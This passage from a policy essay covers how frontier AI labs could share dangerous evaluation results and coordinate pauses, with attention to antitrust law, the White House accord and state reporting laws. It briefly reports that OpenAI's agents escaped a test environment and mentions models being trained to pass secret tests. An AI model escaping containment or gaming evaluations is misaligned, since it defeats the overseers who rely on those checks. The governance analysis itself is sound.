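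Some Chinese developers respond to danger in ways other than slowing down. In October, The Next Web reported that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot gave up some capability to reduce misuse but still released the model. Its weights became public in November, and no later agreement between labs can recall them.

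China also complicates the choice between publishing results and sharing them privately. A published warning could lead Chinese labs, too, to pursue what it describes. Sharing results only among American labs would avoid this, but Chinese labs would then not see the evidence most likely to persuade them to slow down.

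## Agreements to share results and pause, and what the law allows

A lab that tells its rivals about a dangerous result still has to guess what they will do. It would have to guess less if the labs had agreed beforehand which results would trigger a pause and which labs would have to stop work. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed such a plan, which is still the most developed one.

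### Stopping every lab when one model fails

The plan has five steps:

1. A developer or an outside body tests each frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing and releasing similar models. The developer also restricts access to similar models already in use and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers hear about the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
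4. The developer of the failed model contains it, works out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes only when the models meet a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

In the two-lab game, a lab that paused alone got the worst payoff. Under this plan, when one lab reports a failure, its rivals must pause too. If they comply, the reporting lab doesn't fall behind, and its rivals can't respond with pursuit.

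Alaga and Schuett leave open where the danger threshold should be and what makes two models similar. A vague definition of similarity could undermine a pause, because a rival that wanted to continue could simply argue that its model was different. Stopping everyone after any one failure also makes false alarms more common. If each of five labs has an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing a safe model in a given year, all five have a 23% chance of being stopped by a false alarm that year.

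The plan comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who controls the pause.

| Version | Who tests | How other labs hear of a failure | Who checks compliance | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary pausing** | Developers or a third party | Publication | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| **Pausing agreement** | An auditor | The developer tells them | The other developers, with penalties in the contract | The developers together |
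| **Mutual auditor** | One auditor for all labs | The auditor tells them | The auditor | The auditor |
| **Required pausing** | An auditor | A regulator tells them | The regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett see voluntary pausing as a stopgap and think the law should eventually require pauses. In the meantime, they find the mutual auditor particularly promising. Its notice of a failure would be a public signal among the labs if each lab knew the others had received it too. The slowdowns of 2026 were closest to voluntary pausing, since labs published some results and each decided for itself what to do.

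A lab that signed a contract to pause could keep training and pay the penalty, because courts in many countries rarely force a company to do what it promised. Alaga and Schuett suggest making penalties large and tying them to revenue.

They also worry that a leading lab might trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back its rivals, or that a lagging lab might do so to catch up. Which lab gains would depend on what the pause stops. If all research stops, the leading lab can keep selling the best model. If labs can keep refining their methods on small models, the lagging lab has time to close the gap, and capabilities may jump when the pause ends.

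Alaga and Schuett recommend open evaluations that other researchers can check, to prevent anyone from triggering a pause dishonestly. They also recommend keeping parts of the tests secret so that developers can't train models to pass them. An auditor could satisfy both aims by showing the full tests to other auditors but not to developers.

### What the labs have agreed so far

No frontier lab is known to have signed an agreement to pause. Alaga and Schuett wanted the Frontier Model Forum to require a commitment to pause as a condition of membership. The agreement that the Forum's members signed in March 2025 covers only information sharing, and each member decides for itself how to respond to a warning.

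xAI, now SpaceX's AI business, was not a member when the others signed. In the earlier example, leaving out even one of five labs made a club much less useful for coordination.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their findings in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well as its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy.

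The exchange showed that close rivals could test each other's models and publish unflattering results. But the models were already on sale, so neither lab learned much about what the other was building. Labs may be reluctant to go further. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which the proposal that labs scrutinize each other was among the least popular, though more respondents agreed with it than disagreed.

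Outside evaluators are the main alternative for unreleased models, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised them employee-level access. An evaluator embedded in a lab could learn how dangerous and advanced the lab's models were and whether training had stopped. Rivals would learn only what the evaluator was free to tell them, and Anthropic's redactions to METR's October study suggest that this may leave out the best evidence. An evaluator embedded in several labs could audit each on the others' behalf, but only if its contract with each lab allowed it to notify the others.

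The US government can also review frontier models under a voluntary framework from August 2026, which Nolan (2026) describes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. Because the rules are private, outsiders can't tell what a successful review means.

On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promised internal controls, an outside auditor to check whether those controls work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports.

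Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, who reports to that company's board. These steps don't amount to the companies "policing each other", which is what Trump told reporters they would be doing (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of these steps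 commits a company to pause after a failed test or to tell its rivals about the failure.

The following table compares what each arrangement reveals.

| Arrangement | What it reveals | Who learns it | Is it a public signal among labs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Frontier Model Forum agreement** | Danger, and some capabilities | Member firms | Among members, if all receive the same information |
| **2025 cross-evaluation** | Danger from released models | Both labs, then everyone | Yes, once published |
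| **Embedded evaluator** | Danger, capability and compliance | The evaluator | Only the part it publishes |
| **August 2026 framework** | Danger and capability | The US government | No |
| **White House accord** | Compliance with a company's own controls | Its auditor and board | No, unless the reports come out |

Only the embedded evaluator would see all three kinds of information. The auditors hired under the accord could do more if a failure found by any of them stopped every lab. Alaga and Schuett discuss a version with several auditors, but warn that agreeing on one danger threshold across different tests would be hard.

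### Why labs might hold back or shade their results

A sharing agreement also depends on what labs are willing to share. In the 1980s, economists asked whether competing firms would share their private forecasts of demand. Xavier Vives showed in 1984 that when two firms sell similar products, each does better by keeping its forecast private if they compete by choosing how much to produce, but by sharing it if they compete by choosing prices. In 1985, Esther Gal-Or found that firms also do better by keeping their forecasts private in an industry where several firms choose quantities.

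Michael Raith's more general 1996 model explains the pattern. When firms share news about conditions they all face, their choices become more alike. This benefits a firm only if it wants to do more of something when its rivals do more of it.

A simplified version shows how this applies to labs. Suppose a lab's payoff is xa − a²/2 + kab, where a is its action, b is its rival's action, and x is what a test measures. The lab does best by choosing a = x + kb. Only one lab runs the test, and x is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5.

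If the test measures danger, the action is slowing down, and k is positive because each lab wants to slow more when the other does. If the test measures commercial promise, the action is effort on new products, and k is negative because a rival's effort takes away customers. The table gives the tested lab's average payoff.

| What the test measures | Lab always shares the result | Lab never shares the result |
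|---|---|---|
| **Danger (k = 0.5)** | 2.50 | 2.13 |
| **Commercial promise (k = −0.5)** | 0.28 | 0.35 |

If a lab shares its result, both it and its rival choose x/(1 − k). If it keeps the result secret, its rival always chooses 1/(1 − k). The lab's average action is the same either way, but its payoff from action a is a²/2, so it gains if its action varies more with x. Sharing increases this variation when k is positive and reduces it when k is negative. A lab would therefore agree to share evidence of danger but not evidence of progress. Sharing only the evidence of danger is hard when the same test provides both, as with Mythos Preview.

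These averages apply to a lab that decides whether to share before it runs the test. Afterwards, its incentives depend on the result. If the danger turns out to be 1.5, the lab gets 4.5 by sharing and 3.1 by staying silent. If the danger is 0.5, it gets 0.5 by sharing and 1.1 by staying silent. So it would prefer to share alarming results and hide reassuring ones. If the test measures commercial promise, it would prefer to share disappointing results and hide good ones. A lab that can't hide a result may overstate danger or understate progress instead.

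A lab that commits in advance to share every result truthfully can't expect to change its rival's average estimate, since alarming and reassuring results balance out. It benefits from sharing only because the labs can better coordinate their decisions, even if it would gain from its rival's slowdown whatever it did itself. Labs should therefore find it easier to agree on sharing before they test a new generation of models than after one of them has seen the results.

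Even without a prior commitment, a lab may be unable to hide much. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that a seller's silence can reveal bad news if the seller could have proved good news. Similarly, if a rival knows that a lab has run a danger test and could prove the result, it will take silence as a sign that the result was reassuring, so the lab gains nothing by hiding it. But if the rival doesn't know whether the lab ran the test, silence is ambiguous. Labs could reduce this ambiguity by giving a shared auditor a list of planned tests, so that a missing result would be noticed.

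Vives, Gal-Or and Raith all assume that firms are truthful when they share information. Labs would need someone to check the results they share, which is another reason to use an auditor.

### Why sharing is legally safer than pausing

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. But courts treat some agreements, including those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, without considering the reasons for them.

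Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a pause might be illegal per se, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. In Alaga and Schuett's plan, Felstead sees little concern with voluntary pausing, because section 1 requires an agreement, but a high risk with a pausing contract. Separate contracts with a mutual auditor are easier to defend, though one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's products. The problem would largely disappear if a law required labs to stop.

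The better an agreement assures each lab that the others will pause, the greater the labs' legal risk, because the commitments, notices, checks and penalties that provide this assurance would also help a plaintiff prove that the labs had an agreement.

A court that applied the rule of reason might still refuse to count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a pause prompted by a failed evaluation, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people outside the market. But a lab's lawyers would still have to consider the possibility of years of litigation and triple damages.

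Labs can defend an exchange of safety findings more easily than an agreement to pause, because each remains free to build and sell what it likes. US courts generally judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason and are most suspicious when competitors discuss prices or production plans. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A warning that a new model can find zero-day vulnerabilities is similar. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) proposes cooperation that includes joint safety testing and pooled resources as well as shared information.

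Information about compliance is more sensitive because it includes production plans. Labs in a pause would want to know which rivals had stopped training and when they planned to resume. An auditor could confirm compliance without passing any lab's schedule to its rivals.

A US law from 1984, now called the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, makes a similar distinction. It requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to actual losses if the members register the venture. But its protection generally doesn't cover agreements that restrict members' other research. Labs might be able to use it for joint testing, but probably not for a pause.

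Alaga and Schuett suggest that labs could each commit to pause without discussing it with the others, and let a third party report failed tests. Copying a rival's pause is legal if there is no agreement. Offering to pause if rivals do is riskier. In 2006, the FTC settled with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts, whose chief executive had described its pricing plans on a call with investors. The FTC treated the remarks as an invitation to a rival to stop competing on price.

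Anthropic said in June 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. This was also a public conditional offer, although its stated purpose was safety.

### The dispute over an exemption

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that labs would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some conversations about safety. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. A day later Chris Lehane, who heads policy at OpenAI, confirmed that it had by then spent some weeks working with two of its rivals, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes this sequence and explains how it became central to the lawsuit.

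On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, and treats the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. It doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that the plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation.

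The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, and there is little public evidence of one. The September replies were too vague to be strong evidence of a conspiracy, and Google kept releasing models afterwards. Lehane's remark may help the plaintiffs more because it confirms direct contact between the companies, but they could work together on safety without agreeing to slow down.

A lab can also defend itself by showing it had its own reason to stop. Fortune reported in a September 26 headline that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents again escaped a test environment. If this was the pause that OpenAI described on November 30, rivals could have known about it two months earlier.

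AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Critics distrust the request, which Hanley and Rao (2026) call a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in a personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

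The critics' concern is reasonable even if the labs are sincere, because companies protected from antitrust law could keep their lead while new rules made it harder for smaller rivals to catch up. But the concern applies more strongly to an antitrust exemption for a slowdown than to a waiver for discussing test results, since those discussions wouldn't stop any lab from competing.

Altman's position also weakens the case for a broad exemption, because labs can start with measures that need no agreement. But his position doesn't show that they could lawfully agree to a full pause.

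Senators tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Most of the antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One pointed out that industries have often used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another argued that the *Professional Engineers* case may prevent agencies from weighing safety against lost competition.

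Several of the experts favored a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter would reassure labs about federal enforcement but would not stop consumers or state attorneys general from suing. Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal routes leave labs more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

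The Justice Department and the FTC are also revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Felstead reports that several respondents to the agencies' joint inquiry asked for protection for safety work, and wants the agencies to specify in the guidelines when a pause would come under the rule of reason. In September, a senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about such collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. The agencies had apparently not issued new guidelines by mid-November, when the Chamber's experts were still asking for guidance.

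An American exemption would not protect companies in Europe, where Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, writes that there is nobody in Europe to ask for a waiver. The European Commission can give companies informal guidance on new legal questions, but this protects them less than an exemption would.

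### What labs must already report

Labs or officials can get information through reporting laws without any agreement between competitors. The table covers the main requirements of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

| | What the public sees | What only officials see |
|---|---|---|
| **EU code of practice** | Summaries of safety frameworks and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce serious risks | Fuller frameworks and model reports, and serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
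| **SB 53** | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model that summarizes its risk assessments | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and critical incidents within 15 days |
| **RAISE Act** | Information about safety protocols | Safety incidents within 72 hours |

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act is due to follow in January 2027. Signing the EU code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess risks and report serious incidents even if they don't sign.

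Labs can use the public documents as public signals to one another, but SB 53 lets a lab redact trade secrets from them and wait until a new model's release to publish its report on it. The reports on internal use matter more for a pause because they cover models that rivals have not seen. Labs send these reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, which doesn't have to share them with other labs. Starting in 2027, the office will publish an annual summary of incident reports without identifying the companies.

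Officials could create a public signal by sending the same warning to every frontier lab at once, as a regulator would in Alaga and Schuett's legally required version of coordinated pausing. Labs would not have to negotiate with each other, so they would face less antitrust risk. None of the three sets of rules requires officials to do this.

The laws also can't make a lab report an incident it hasn't noticed. SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so it would not have shortened the seven months Anthropic took to find the January 2026 incident, even if that incident had been serious enough to require a report.
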